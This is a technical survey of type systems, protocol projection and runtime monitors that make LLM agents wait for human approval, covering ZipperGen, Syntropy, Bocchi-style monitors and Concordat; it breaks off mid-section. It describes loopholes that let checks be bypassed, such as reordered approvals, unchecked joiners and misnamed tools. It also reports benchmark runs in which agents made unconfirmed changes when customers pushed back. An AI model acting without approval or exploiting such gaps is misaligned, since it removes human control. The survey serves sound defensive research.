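The checker rejects Q at the `invite` line. Working from the bottom up, it adds (c, reviewer) to the list at `extend`. The next line up, `invite`, receives the channel `c`, and the rule for receiving a channel requires that no permission on that channel be missing. Only a message on `c` could supply the missing permission, and no such message can arrive before the program has `c`.

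The paper pairs Q with a harmless process, P, in which one program receives the channel, then the permission on that channel, and only then the extension. P passes, although P and Q both use `subm` according to the same two-message protocol.

The rule for receiving a role is stricter than necessary. As written, it applies only if the rest of the program needs the arriving permission and does not already have it. The professor's program in Q receives a permission and stops without using it, so it also fails, even though it is harmless.

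### Type preservation and type safety

The two main results are as follows:

Type preservation means that if a process P is well typed, written Δ; Γ ⊢Σ P, and P reduces to Q, then there is a Δ′ such that Δ → Δ′ and Q is well typed under Δ′, with Γ and Σ unchanged (Δ′; Γ ⊢Σ Q).

Type safety.        If P is a well-typed process and P →* Q,
                    then Q is not an authorisation error.
```

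As in the basic theory, the conversation uses up its type as messages are exchanged, so Δ may change to Δ′. The set Σ stays the same, so if no permissions are missing at the start, none are missing after any number of steps.

This works because a minus mark on a program's next action leaves a pair on the checker's list. Only an earlier line that receives the permission could cross the pair off, and no line comes before the next action. The list is therefore not empty, so the system is not well typed. When an authorisation message arrives during a run, it changes the minus marks that follow to plus marks. The checker already discounted these marks when it crossed the pair off, so the list for the remaining program is still empty.

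Type preservation also means the messages follow the protocol, and the two sides of an authorisation message agree on which role it concerns. It does not mean the conversation finishes. If the professor's permission never arrives, the professor's program waits at `auth1` forever. This is not an authorisation error, because the program needs no further permission to wait.

The small language behind these theorems supports sending, receiving, creating channels and running programs in parallel, but not loops or a choice between messages. The editor in the example cannot decline to appoint the professor, and the reviewer cannot choose between `accept` and `reject`, which the earlier version of the protocol allowed. The system of Baltazar and colleagues has both choice and repetition, so adding them looks feasible, but the 2014 theorem doesn't cover them.

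### A permission need not exist before the run

A check made before the run can deal with permissions that are settled only during the run. The student's program passes the check even though, when it starts, the student has no permission to act as reviewer and may never have heard of the paper.

The checker requires that the protocol include the message carrying the permission, and that the program receive the permission on a line before the one that uses it. The check does not depend on when `auth2` arrives. If `assist` is a shared channel, the check does not depend on which student gets `auth2` either, because several students' programs may wait on that channel and the first to receive the `read` message joins the conversation. The program can therefore be checked in advance even though these details are decided at run time.

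If the editor appoints the reviewer by telephone, or by ticking a box on an administration page, the protocol contains no message for the program to receive. The checker will then reject an accurate `reviewer-` because there is no appointment message before it, but it will accept `reviewer+` written from the start because it treats every plus mark in the original text as true.

That second option does not exclude the rival from the previous section. If `journal` is a shared channel, the rival can run an exact copy of the professor's program, including its `professor+`, and the copy passes the check. If the copy reaches `journal` first, the editor's program sends it the channel and then authorises it to act as reviewer, and no authorisation error occurs. The types track a permission as it passes from one program to the next, but someone outside the theory has to make sure that the program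 containing `professor+` acts for the professor.

### Giving a permission and losing it

In the 2014 system, a participant who gives another a permission also keeps it. The rule for authorisation messages leaves the rest of the giver's program unchanged. The journal example depends on this, since the professor sends the verdict after authorising the student. Ghilezan and colleagues describe their paper as a first step. They planned to add ways to remove and lend permissions, and to order the roles so that a checker could rule out leaks of authorisation.

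In *A Typed Model for Dynamic Authorizations*, Ghilezan, Jakšić and colleagues (2016) took the opposite approach, in which whoever passes on a permission loses it. They dropped roles and protocols to study this in isolation, so a permission in their model only allows a program to use a channel.

Their example is a bank. A client applies for credit through the bank's portal, and the portal brings in a teller, who makes the decision. It seems reasonable for the teller to announce the result to the client in the bank's name. But joining the conversation gives the teller only access to the channel, and the right to speak for the bank has to come separately. They present the case in prose and a message chart. In their notation, the hand-over might look like this:

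```
portal    (client)(desk) desk⟨client⟩. 0
teller    (desk) desk(client). client!outcome. 0
```

A name in brackets before a program, as in `(client)P`, is a scope. It means that everything in P has permission to use that channel. The action `desk⟨client⟩` sends the permission for `client` over `desk`, and `desk(client)` receives it. After this step the permission has moved:

```
portal    (desk) 0
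teller    (desk)(client) client!outcome. 0
```

The typing rules are short enough to give in full. Each one calculates `need`, the set of channels for which a program requires permission from outside:

```
program       need                                condition
0             nothing
P | Q         need(P) ∪ need(Q)
(new a)P      need(P)                             a not in need(P)
(a)P          need(P) without a
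a!b. P        need(P) and a
a?x. P        need(P) and a                       x not in need(P)
a⟨b⟩. P       need(P), a and b                    b not in need(P)
a(b). P       need(P) without b, and then a
```

A program is well typed if it needs no further permissions. Both the portal and the teller meet this requirement. If the portal tried to send the client another message after the hand-over, it would break the condition for `a⟨b⟩`, because the rest of its program would need the permission it had just given away. The professor's verdict in the journal example would break the same condition. To make that protocol work, the student would have to send the permission back with the report. The model allows this, so it can express lending a permission as well as giving it away.

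Ghilezan and colleagues prove the same kind of safety theorem for this model. If P needs nothing and P →* Q, then Q is not an error, meaning that all its next actions have permission.

Yielding is less strict than it sounds, though. The model treats `(a)(P | Q)` as the same as `(a)P | (a)Q`, so a permission around two parallel programs becomes one permission for each. This is deliberate, because it seemed unreasonable that one part of a program could give away another part's permission. But it also means that the following passes the check:

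```
(a)(b)(  b⟨a⟩. 0   |   a!c. 0  )
```

The left half gives away the permission for `a`, but the right half keeps using `a`. An agent running two workers at once could hand over its authority through one and keep it in the other.

The check also rejects some programs that are perfectly safe. This is one of two examples in the paper:

```
(a)(b)(  b?x. x!b. 0   |   b!a. a?x. 0  )
```

The right half sends the name `a` over `b`. The left half receives it as `x` and then sends `b` on it. Since `x` has become `a`, and both halves have permission for `a`, every action has permission and the system runs to the end. The checker still rejects the system, because the left half receives an unknown channel `x` and then uses it, which the condition for `a?x` forbids. In the other example, a program holds two permissions for the same channel, gives one away and uses the other. The checker rejects this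 too, because a set cannot contain the same permission twice.

### Counting permissions

A longer 2016 journal version of the 2014 work reintroduces roles and adopts scopes. Its basic resource is a channel paired with a role, which represents the right to act on that channel in that role. An action is an authorisation error if it is not inside a scope for its channel and role.

The problem of counting remained. Pantović, Prokić and Vieira (2018), in *A Calculus for Modeling Floating Authorizations*, start from software licences. A university with one licence and two students might look like this:

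```
(license)( Alice | Bob )
```

Either Alice or Bob may use the licence, but not both. When Bob uses it, its scope shrinks to Bob's program, and Alice gets stuck if she tries to use the software. Someone outside the university, such as Carol, can get a licence only if a holder explicitly transfers one to her, and the holder then loses it.

In this calculus, a scope around two programs stands for one permission that they share. To type the scope, the checker adds up the permissions each program needs instead of taking their union, so two programs that both use `a` need permission for `a` twice. This closes the loophole with the two workers, because they would need two permissions for `a`, one to give away and one to use, and the scope `(a)` provides only one.

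Pantović and colleagues also deal with programs that receive a channel and use a permission they already hold. In their example, Alice is waiting to learn how her university will assess her:

```
(exam)(minitest)(alice) alice?x. x?Task. DoTask
```

Alice has permission for `exam` and `minitest`, and will use whichever channel she receives. The type of the channel `alice` lists the names that others may send on it, here `exam` and `minitest`. The checker ensures that Alice holds a permission for every name on the list and that nobody sends a name that isn't on it, so it would reject a program that sent her `viva`.

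Types can handle a resource chosen at runtime, as long as they list the candidates in advance. Channels created at runtime are harder to handle because another program cannot already hold permission for a channel that did not exist. That program must either receive the permission in a message or put a scope around the channel name it receives.

The scope construct needs care. In `comm?x. (x) P`, the program receives a name and immediately has permission to use it, though nobody granted that permission. Pantović and colleagues suggest reserving the construct for the trusted computing base, the part of a system that everyone else has to trust, and having ordinary programs pass permissions in messages. The same precaution would suit the plus marks of 2014, since they also let a programmer create a permission by writing it down.

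Separating a permission from the name of a channel also has a practical use. A broker can forward a channel without being able to use it:

```
(comm) comm?x. (forward) forward!x. 0
```

An agent that routes work to other agents could pass on the journal's channel this way without ever having permission to act on it.

The 2018 safety theorem again rules out errors after any number of steps. Its definition of an error is slightly narrower, because it requires two programs that are ready to exchange a message but lack a permission for it. This calculus does have a form of repetition, in which a receiver starts a new copy of its program for each message. It still has no choice between messages. Pantović and colleagues left this out to focus on permissions, and they expect it to be easy to add.

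All of this remains theory. The original role system, the 2014 and 2016 workshop papers and the 2018 paper report neither an implementation nor a machine-checked proof. Baltazar and colleagues had yet to implement a checker. The 2018 rules lead to a decidable check, and Pantović and colleagues had started on an efficient procedure. Their proofs and those in the 2016 workshop paper are done by hand. This is a reason for some caution because mistakes were later found in published proofs about ordinary session types, although the languages here are much smaller.

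### What the 2014 theorem assumes

A system of delegated agents must meet four conditions before the type-safety theorem applies to it:

1. Every participant is type-checked, because the theorem is about a whole system P, and the rule for programs running side by side requires a typing of each one.
2. Every change of authority is a message in the typed protocol, because receiving a role in such a message is the only step that takes a pair off the list of missing permissions.
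3. Every act passes through a typed channel, because an authorisation error is by definition a send or a receive, so a program that opened the paper in some other way would commit no error that the theorem excludes.
4. The role in the type matches what the principal granted, because the checker takes the plus marks in the original programs, and the grants in the protocol, exactly as it finds them.

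## Deriving each agent's part from one global protocol

The first of these conditions requires a checker to type every participant, but a language model has no program text to check. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out from them whether the model will wait for permission before sending a verdict.

One answer is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, exchange the messages and call the model only for values, such as the wording of a report or a yes-or-no decision. A checker can then type-check the software and treat the model as an unknown function inside it. ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework from 2026, works this way. A designer writes one global workflow, and ZipperGen projects it to a program for each participant and runs those programs concurrently.

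### Model calls as opaque actions

The workflow language has six forms:

```
P ::=  msg A(x) → B(y)               A sends x, B stores it as y
    |  act A : y = f(x)              A runs the action f
    |  P1 ; P2                       P1, then P2
    |  if c @ B then P1 else P2      B decides
    |  while c @ B do P1 exit P2     B decides before each pass
    |  ε                             nothing
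```

An action `f` takes typed inputs and returns typed outputs. It may be a call to a language model, a plain calculation, an operation on the outside world such as sending an email, or a question to a person. The theory assumes nothing about how `f` produces its output. A model that writes the review can return any text, but the workflow fixes who receives that text and what happens next. Concordat, a system that enforces a protocol on a model as it runs, handles the harder case in which the model chooses the messages itself.

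The workflow also determines what information each model receives. In one of ZipperGen's examples, two models judge whether a patient has a given illness, then exchange verdicts and reconsider until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Anyone can confirm from the workflow that their first judgements are independent, because no message passes between the two models before that point.

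Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, describes a language called plumbing that uses types in a similar way. In his example, a group of agents writes a cover letter for a job application. One agent checks the draft against the applicant's source material, and another, the critic, judges whether the letter is persuasive. The critic has no input that carries the source material, so it doesn't need to be prompted to ignore it. But the critic also receives the first agent's free-text commentary, which could quote the source material.

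### Choices with an owner

Ordinary projection fails when a participant cannot infer another participant's choice from the messages it receives. In ZipperGen, a choice is a separate step with an owner, and projection adds the messages that announce it.

Suppose an orchestrator has a task, a planner drafts a plan, a reviewer approves or rejects the plan, and an executor carries it out:

```
msg Orchestrator(task) → Planner(task);
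act Planner : plan = draft(task);
msg Planner(plan) → Reviewer(plan);
msg Planner(plan) → Executor(plan);
act Reviewer : ok = review(plan);
if ok @ Reviewer then
    act Executor : result = run(plan);
    msg Executor(result) → Orchestrator(answer)
else
    msg Reviewer("rejected") → Orchestrator(answer)
```

With these messages alone, an ordinary global type would have no projection onto the executor, which must send a result in one branch and stop in the other. ZipperGen first lists everyone who appears in either branch, apart from the owner. Here that gives the executor and the orchestrator. The reviewer's program then sends each of them a control message containing `true` or `false`, and their programs branch on it:

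```
Executor        receive plan from Planner
                receive decision from Reviewer
                    true:   result = run(plan)
                            send result to Orchestrator
                    false:  stop

Orchestrator    send task to Planner
                receive decision from Reviewer
                    true:   receive answer from Executor
                    false:  receive answer from Reviewer
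```

The planner appears in neither branch, so it gets no control message. Each control message carries a tag reserved for that choice, so a program cannot process an ordinary message, such as a plan, as a decision.

The two branches always sit under an explicit decision, so projection never has to merge them and works for every workflow. By contrast, *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) follows the usual theory and defines projection and merging as partial functions, which give no result for some protocols.

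The generated programs also prevent an easy mistake in handwritten code. A programmer might write the orchestrator as a polling loop that takes whichever message arrives first. The reviewer sends its approval to the executor and the orchestrator on separate queues, so a fast executor could report its result before the orchestrator receives the approval. The orchestrator would then have the result of a plan it had no record of anyone approving. A test would catch this only if the executor happened to be quick. An executor written as a polling loop would be worse, because it would run the plan as soon as the planner sent it, without waiting for approval. In the generated programs, every receive specifies its sender, so an early result stays in its queue until the orchestrator has received the reviewer's decision.

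The extra messages add little overhead, since each decision among n participants needs at most n − 1 of them, but they can reveal information. If the reviewer owns the choice between accepting and rejecting a paper, and the editor then writes to the author in both branches, projection will make the reviewer send a control message to the author too, because the author appears in both branches. The author will receive this message directly from the reviewer, before the editor has announced anything. To keep reviewers anonymous, a journal would have the reviewer send the verdict to the editor as an ordinary message and make the editor the owner of the choice.

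### What the theorems cover

ZipperGen's developers proved three results about every well-typed workflow P. Let D be the set of programs that projection derives from P, and let *erase* be the operation that deletes the control messages from a run:

```
1.  For every run M of P, some run M′ of D has erase(M′) = M.
2.  For every complete run M′ of D, erase(M′) is a run of P.
3.  Every partial run of D extends to a complete run of D.
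```

The first two together mean that the separate programs do exactly what the global workflow describes, apart from the control messages. The third is deadlock-freedom.

Sequences are the hard part of the proof because `P1 ; P2` lets an agent that has finished its part of `P1` start `P2` while others are still working on `P1`. If the workflow above continued with a step in which the planner archives its notes, the planner could do so while the reviewer was still reading. The central lemma shows that the other agents can always finish `P1` in a way that fits what the early starters have already done in `P2`. The developers checked the lemma and all three results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean versions of the first two results include an extra hypothesis that ordinary messages and actions never use the reserved tag.

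ZipperGen guarantees deadlock-freedom only for the coordination layer. The theorems concern runs that end, so they assume that every loop eventually stops. In the diagnosis example, the limit on rounds works only if the action that counts the rounds adds one each time. The theorems also don't guarantee that a model call will return. If the reviewer's model hangs, the executor and the orchestrator wait, and the developers have left timeouts to future work.

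### Workflows that a model writes during the run

A designer cannot always write the workflow beforehand, because the right division of labour may depend on the task. ZipperGen offers a planner action for such cases. When the run reaches it, a language model receives the current input values, the available participants and actions, and the rules of the workflow language, and writes a new workflow. ZipperGen checks the syntax, the types and the flow of data. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and its rejected attempt, and tries again. Once a workflow passes, ZipperGen projects it and runs it. The new workflow needs no proof of its own, because the theorems hold for every well-typed workflow.

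The new workflow has its own participants and variables, and it returns a single value to the outer workflow. By default, it may only use the supplied actions, in sequence. The designer can also allow branches, loops, and new actions that call a model or do a plain calculation.

The developers tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025. Each had to write a workflow that split an arithmetic expression among three calculators. If the expression involved division by zero, the whole answer was supposed to be 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts in each. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini never produced a valid workflow at the first attempt but always did within eight, and nine of its workflows gave the right answer. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow. Current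 models would presumably do much better. The wrong workflows were well typed and free of deadlock, but they applied the rule about zero only to the fraction and so returned −10 instead of 0.

A model could misplace an approval in the same way. If the supplied actions include `ask_professor` and `send_verdict`, a workflow that calls `send_verdict` without calling `ask_professor` can pass every check as long as its data types fit. The model decides where the approval goes, whereas the designer would put it in the right place in a workflow written by hand. It is safer to keep both actions in the outer workflow and let the planner produce only a draft report.

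### Generating conventional agents

Global types can also be used to produce agents without language models. In *Correct implementation of agent interaction protocols*, Bergenti, Egidi and colleagues (2025) start from the protocols of FIPA, a standards committee for software agents. In one of these, an initiator asks a broker to get a job done, and the broker looks for willing agents in a group whose size isn't known in advance. To describe such groups, Bergenti and colleagues add role sets to global types. A role set is a group of agents that follow the same local type and communicate only with a coordinator, here the broker.

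Their tool projects the global type to a local type for each agent, then translates each local type into a program in Jadescript, an agent programming language. They prove session fidelity for a simplified core of Jadescript. Because the tool generates each program from the protocol, nobody has to check the program against the protocol afterwards.

Projection can fail here in the usual way, for example if the designer forgets to make the broker send `stop` to the group when it refuses a job. ZipperGen would add that message automatically.

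The generated code is a skeleton that fixes the messages but leaves placeholders for the data they carry and for the conditions that decide between them. A programmer fills in these placeholders afterwards, and could fill one with a model call, which would effectively make it an opaque action.

The rules for joining the group are much less strict. When an agent starts, it sends `Hello` to the coordinator, which adds the agent's address to its list until a timeout expires. The tool doesn't otherwise check who the sender is. The session-fidelity theorem starts from a configuration in which the members are already in place, so a rival who sent `Hello` in time would count as one of them. Bergenti and colleagues rejected the central registry of Deniélou and Yoshida as a likely bottleneck and a poor fit for independent agents. That registry didn't check anyone's right to join either, so the journal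 would be no less protected against a rival joining without it.

### Letting a model refine a protocol

A language model can also propose changes to the protocol itself. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, a system in which a model receives one role's local type and proposes replacements for it. A valid replacement, or refinement, is a subtype that can replace the original without causing a deadlock anywhere else.

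When messages wait in queues, a refinement may reorder them as well as make the changes that ordinary subtyping allows. For example, an editor who must collect report 1 and then report 2 from different reviewers can collect them in reverse order. No algorithm can decide in general whether one type is a subtype of another under these rules, so the available checkers reject some valid refinements.

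Syntropy applies two checks. While the model writes, a filter examines the unfinished type after each token and drops it if no ending could make it valid. A stricter checker then examines the finished type. On 100 test protocols, with a fine-tuned model of seven billion parameters, 60.4% of the grammatical outputs were valid refinements without these checks and 99.2% with them. The checks required about three times as many tokens. The scoring used an existing checker from which Li and colleagues had adapted their own. The remaining 0.8% passed the adapted checker but failed the original. Anyone who needs certainty would therefore also need to run the original checker and discard whatever it rejects.

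Li and colleagues also gave the same prompts to two much larger models without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 produced refinements for only 18% of the protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, while every fine-tuned model produced them for all the protocols. Of the refinements GPT-5.5 did produce, 99.3% were valid. The prompt or the unusual notation is a more likely cause of the low coverage than a lack of ability, because an exact copy of the original type counts as a refinement and both models can surely copy.

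For delegated agents there is a more serious problem, and it lies in the definition of a valid refinement. One of the reordering rules lets a role send a message before it has received the messages that were due to come first. Suppose the professor (P) must approve the verdict before the agent sends it to the editor (E):

```
original      P & approve().  E ⊕ final().  end
refinement    E ⊕ final().    P & approve().  end
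```

The second type is a valid refinement of the first. Every message still arrives and no participant gets stuck, but the agent sends the verdict before the professor has approved it. The rule doesn't apply if the professor can also answer `refuse` and the agent then sends nothing, because the verdict then follows only one of the two answers. A protocol with real approvals should therefore always include the refusal.

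### Permission in a generated workflow

A generated program can place an action after an approval, and the model cannot change that order. But the guarantee covers only the order that the designer wrote. In ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents*, a writer drafts a tweet and an editor decides whether to approve it. If the editor refuses, the writer revises the tweet and sends it to the user without a second approval. That may be fine when the user is the person who asked for the tweet. If the same workflow sent its output to a journal instead, it would still be free of deadlock, but the journal could receive a revision that the editor had never approved.

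The workflow also does not specify who fills each place in it. A person can complete a human action at the command line or through an adapter such as Telegram, and the theorems hold whoever that person is. They would also hold if a language model gave the approval, because a model call and a question to a person look the same from the outside.

An approval can also go out of date before an agent relies on it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) extends ZipperGen so that the owner of a choice can test for this. In its example, the owner checks that the software passed a test and that the pass is still valid at the test runner's latest visible event. An event is visible if it happened at the owner or if a chain of messages has carried news of it there. The check would therefore not detect a withdrawal that has not yet reached the owner.

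None of this records permission as such. What follows is a sketch of how ZipperGen might gain the authorisation sets of Ghilezan and colleagues, which nobody has implemented or proved sound. The designer would label each message and action with the role in which the participant performs it, and a new kind of message would grant a role. After projection, a checker would work backwards through each program as in the 2014 system, with N as the set of roles for which permission is missing:

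```
step                              missing before it, if N is missing after it

send, receive or act as r         N and r
grant r to someone                N and r
receive a grant of r              N without r
S1 ; S2                           work through S2, then S1
if ... then S1 else S2            whatever either branch gives
while ... do S exit E             what E gives for N, and what S gives for nothing
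```

A program would pass if everything still missing at its start was among the roles that its participant held from the outset.

Suppose `run(plan)` requires the role of operator, and the reviewer grants that role to the executor at the start of the `true` branch. The executor's program passes. If `run(plan)` came before the decision, the executor would lack the operator role and its program would fail. The last two rows go beyond the 2014 system. A grant that arrives in only one branch doesn't count after the branches rejoin, and a grant inside a loop doesn't count after the loop, since the loop may not run. The soundness proof would have to cover both cases.

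The check would be most useful for workflows that a model writes. ZipperGen already rejects such workflows if they contain type errors and returns the error message, and it could treat a missing permission the same way. The model could not bypass the check by writing its own grant, because whoever grants a role must already hold it, and the new participants would start with only the roles the outer workflow gave them. The reordered verdict would also fail the check if `approve` carried the permission to send it.

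The designer would still have to decide which roles each participant holds at the start, and nothing in the workflow could show that this decision was right. The workflow would also represent `run(plan)` as a single act by an operator, so its type would be the same even if the code behind `run` emailed the plan to a competitor.

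## Enforcing a protocol on a language model while it runs

ZipperGen meets the first condition by not letting the model choose the messages. An ordinary agent does choose its own tool calls, so the alternative is to leave the model unchecked and put a monitor between it and everything else. The monitor is conventional software that its users trust to block any message or call the protocol doesn't allow.

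### A local type as a monitor

*Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, 2013) develops the theory of monitoring for a network of ocean sensors. Outside groups wrote programs for that network in various languages, and most languages have no checker for session types.

The designer writes a global type and projects it as usual. Each unchecked participant gets a monitor that stores the participant's local type. The monitor lets a message through if it fits the type, then moves on to the rest of the type. It drops any other message and stays at the same point in the type.

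Suppose the professor's agent acts as reviewer. Its local type is to receive a paper from the editor and then send the editor either `accept` or `reject`:

```
agent's action             type allows at that point     result

send accept to editor      receive paper                 dropped
receive paper              receive paper                 passes
send accepted to author    accept or reject to editor    dropped
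send reject to editor      accept or reject to editor    passes
send accept to editor      nothing                       dropped
```

The monitor also checks incoming messages. If the editor's program sent a second paper, the monitor would remove it from the queue before the agent received it. It would not remove a paper containing hidden instructions, because such a paper is still a file.

A type can also put conditions on values. In Bocchi and colleagues' cash-machine example, a client may withdraw only a positive amount no larger than the balance, and a monitor drops a message that reports a balance of −100. Each monitor works alone, so it needs access to every value in its conditions. Suppose one participant sends a number x to a second, and a third must later send a number smaller than x. The third participant's monitor never receives x, so it can't check the condition. In a longer version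 from 2017, Bocchi and colleagues define which global types avoid this problem and show that an algorithm can identify them before the run.

### What the theorems promise

Let P be any program and M a monitor with local type T. A program satisfies T if it sends only what T allows and accepts what T tells it to receive whenever it is waiting for a message. In simplified form, the main results are:

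```
Local safety.    For every P, the pair P | M satisfies T.

Global safety.   If every participant has a monitor, the network
                 satisfies all of their local types.

Transparency.    If P already satisfies T, then P | M behaves like P.
```

Local safety places no condition on P, so the theorem would hold even if an attacker controlled every word the model writes. Transparency ensures that a participant who follows the protocol loses nothing by having a monitor. This matters because a monitor that dropped every message would also be safe.

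Global safety can hold even when a message is altered in transit. If the agent, as reviewer, sends `reject` and somebody changes it to `accept` before it reaches the editor, both monitors let their message through, because the reviewer may send either one and the editor may receive either one. Bocchi and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, session fidelity, which excludes this case, but their proof assumes that the network delivers messages unaltered.

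The 2017 version also covers mixed networks, where only some participants have monitors. A journal could type-check the editor's program, run it without a monitor, and put monitors only around the agents. This makes the first condition easier to meet, because each participant must be either type-checked or behind a trusted monitor.

None of these theorems guarantees that the conversation will finish. A program that never sends anything satisfies its local type. When a monitor drops an outgoing message, the program continues as though the message had been sent, so the professor's agent might report a verdict that the editor never received. Bocchi and colleagues left better error handling to future work.

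Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, show what a monitor can enforce on a language model. They write rules about an agent's tool calls in temporal logic and turn each rule into a finite automaton. If a rule requires approval before a refund, the monitor can block any refund call made without approval. If a rule requires every request to eventually get a response, there is no call to block, because the response could still come. The monitor can only keep that rule pending and record a failure if the session ends without a response. The monitor can therefore stop a premature verdict, but it can't make the agent deliver one by the deadline.

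### Checking who may join

In Bocchi and colleagues' theory, a participant joins a session by accepting an invitation to a role. Each participant's monitor lists the invitations that the participant may send or accept, a check that the original type system lacked. If the rival's monitor does not list the reviewer role, it discards the invitation, and the rival never joins.

But the list doesn't change during the run. Messages within a session carry only numbers, text and true-or-false values, so they cannot hand over a role. The professor's `auth2` message to the student would be treated as ordinary data and give the student no new permission. A monitor could instead add a role to its list whenever an authorisation message arrived. That would turn the plus and minus marks of Ghilezan and colleagues into a runtime check, but the theorems above do not cover that check.

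Researchers are still developing monitors of this kind. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) describes how to generate them for MAVLink, a protocol for communicating with drones, and place them at the edge of the network. Larsen, Scalas and colleagues put monitors inside the network, where a programmable switch can discard an invalid message before it reaches another machine.

### Withholding the tool

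These monitors block illegal actions when a participant attempts them. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library designed to prevent such attempts by giving the model, at each turn, only the tools that are legal at that point in the protocol.

A programmer writes an agent as a Python class and labels each tool with the state in which the model may use it and the state that follows. Sikaroudi's example is an agent that issues refunds. A reviewer's agent might look like this:

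```python
class ReviewAgent(Agent):
    final = {"sent"}

    @tool(when="start", then="reading")
    def open_paper(self) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="reading", then="awaiting_professor")
    def draft_verdict(self, text: str) -> None: ...

    @human(when="awaiting_professor",
           approve="approved", reject="reading")
    def ask_professor(self) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="approved", then="sent")
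    def send_verdict(self) -> None: ...
```

Concordat builds a finite-state protocol from these labels and checks it when Python loads the class. Every state must be reachable from the start and have a route to a final state. If the programmer forgot `send_verdict`, the library would reject the class, because the agent could never reach `sent`.

In the `reading` state, the model receives only the `draft_verdict` tool. If it calls `send_verdict` anyway, the library returns an error before any of the tool's code runs. The model can tell from the error that the call did nothing, which it could not tell if the message were dropped. Each successful result also lists the tools now available. Sikaroudi added this list after a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer available.

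The model can request a step marked `@human`, but it cannot decide the outcome. Concordat passes the request to an approver function that the application supplies, and the answer determines the next state. The protocol does not specify who answers, so the programmer has to connect that function to the professor.

The states record which tools have run, but not what the model passed to them. If `send_verdict` accepted text, the model could send a different verdict from the one that was approved, so in the example it takes none. `draft_verdict` should store the text, `ask_professor` should show it to the professor, and `send_verdict` should send the stored text.

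### Sub-agents and subclasses

Concordat also limits how many tokens, tool calls and dollars an agent may use. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's allowance is deducted from the first agent's. An agent with 50,000 tokens that gives away 20,000 keeps 30,000, so the two can't both use the same tokens. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over −20,000 tokens would have left the first agent with 70,000. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next release.

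This attenuates budgets, but not permission to use tools. Session delegation hands over the remainder of a running protocol, but Concordat can't yet do this for a sub-agent. The sub-agent follows the protocol of its own class, and the library doesn't check whether that class allows more than the delegating agent could do.

Concordat does make such a comparison when a programmer extends an existing class. Suppose someone writes a subclass of `ReviewAgent` with a new tool, `send_now`, that leads directly from `reading` to `sent`. Concordat follows every possible run of the subclass and tracks which states the parent could be in, ignoring tools the parent lacks. When the subclass reaches `sent` through `send_now`, the parent can only be in `reading`, so the library rejects the subclass and prints the route that the parent requires. A subclass must also leave every human step to a human.

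The rule is stricter about order than Syntropy's refinements, which can move a verdict ahead of an approval. But it compares only the names of states and tools. A subclass could add a tool called `save_notes` that starts and ends in `reading`, and Concordat would accept it even if the tool's code emailed the verdict to the editor.

### Customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent under test handles bookings. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The simulated customers normally cooperate, so Sikaroudi instructed them to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking". If the agent asked again, the customer would say yes, so a careful agent could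 still complete every task.

The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and could use all its tools at any time. The Concordat agent had a protocol with two states. It could look up information in either state, but could change the database only in the state `confirmed`. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent into `confirmed`, and any other customer message moved it out.

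| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three rounds of the tasks but exclude some runs that Sikaroudi lost to a usage limit. The difference in violations is highly significant for both models (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Haiku and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-4.1), although the Haiku test treats repeated runs of the same task as independent. The standard Haiku agent broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks with cooperative customers, so the prompt failed only when customers objected to it.

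The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Sikaroudi points out that the protocol and the scoring use the same keyword test, so the Concordat agent could only score zero. The test would accept "yes, but not that one" as consent. One "yes" also makes every database tool available until the customer writes again, so the agent could describe one change, make a different one, and still count as compliant. Sikaroudi recommends a button or another structured confirmation for real use.

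The standard agent's violations are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that came before 49 of them. In 47, the customer had pushed back or had confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", which the policy arguably does not accept as confirmation. The strongest current models might commit fewer violations under this pressure, but the experiment did not test that.

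Task success did not differ significantly for either model (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for GPT-4.1), but a sample this small could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points. With Haiku, only the standard agent passed in 13 runs, and only the Concordat agent passed in 6. In 11 of those 13, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent had made the change without getting a yes. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent to keep asking instead of transferring the customer. The GPT-4.1 runs came after this change, so they can't show whether it would have helped Haiku.

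In the first Haiku round, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks from τ-bench, because the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and an unauthorised change can still produce the right booking. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that, across three models, between 27% and 78% of the successes on τ-bench involved some breach of procedure. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since they include false statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. But a journal that checked only whether its agents delivered the right verdict would not notice that nobody had approved it.

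### Protocol state in XFlow

Concordat covers one agent at a time. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, present a language for workflows with several agents and people. The designer divides the work into stages and declares which values each participant may read and write at each stage. A verdict could have this declaration:

```
verdict:
  type: string
  source_policy: reviewer_only
  commit_policy: requires_human
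```

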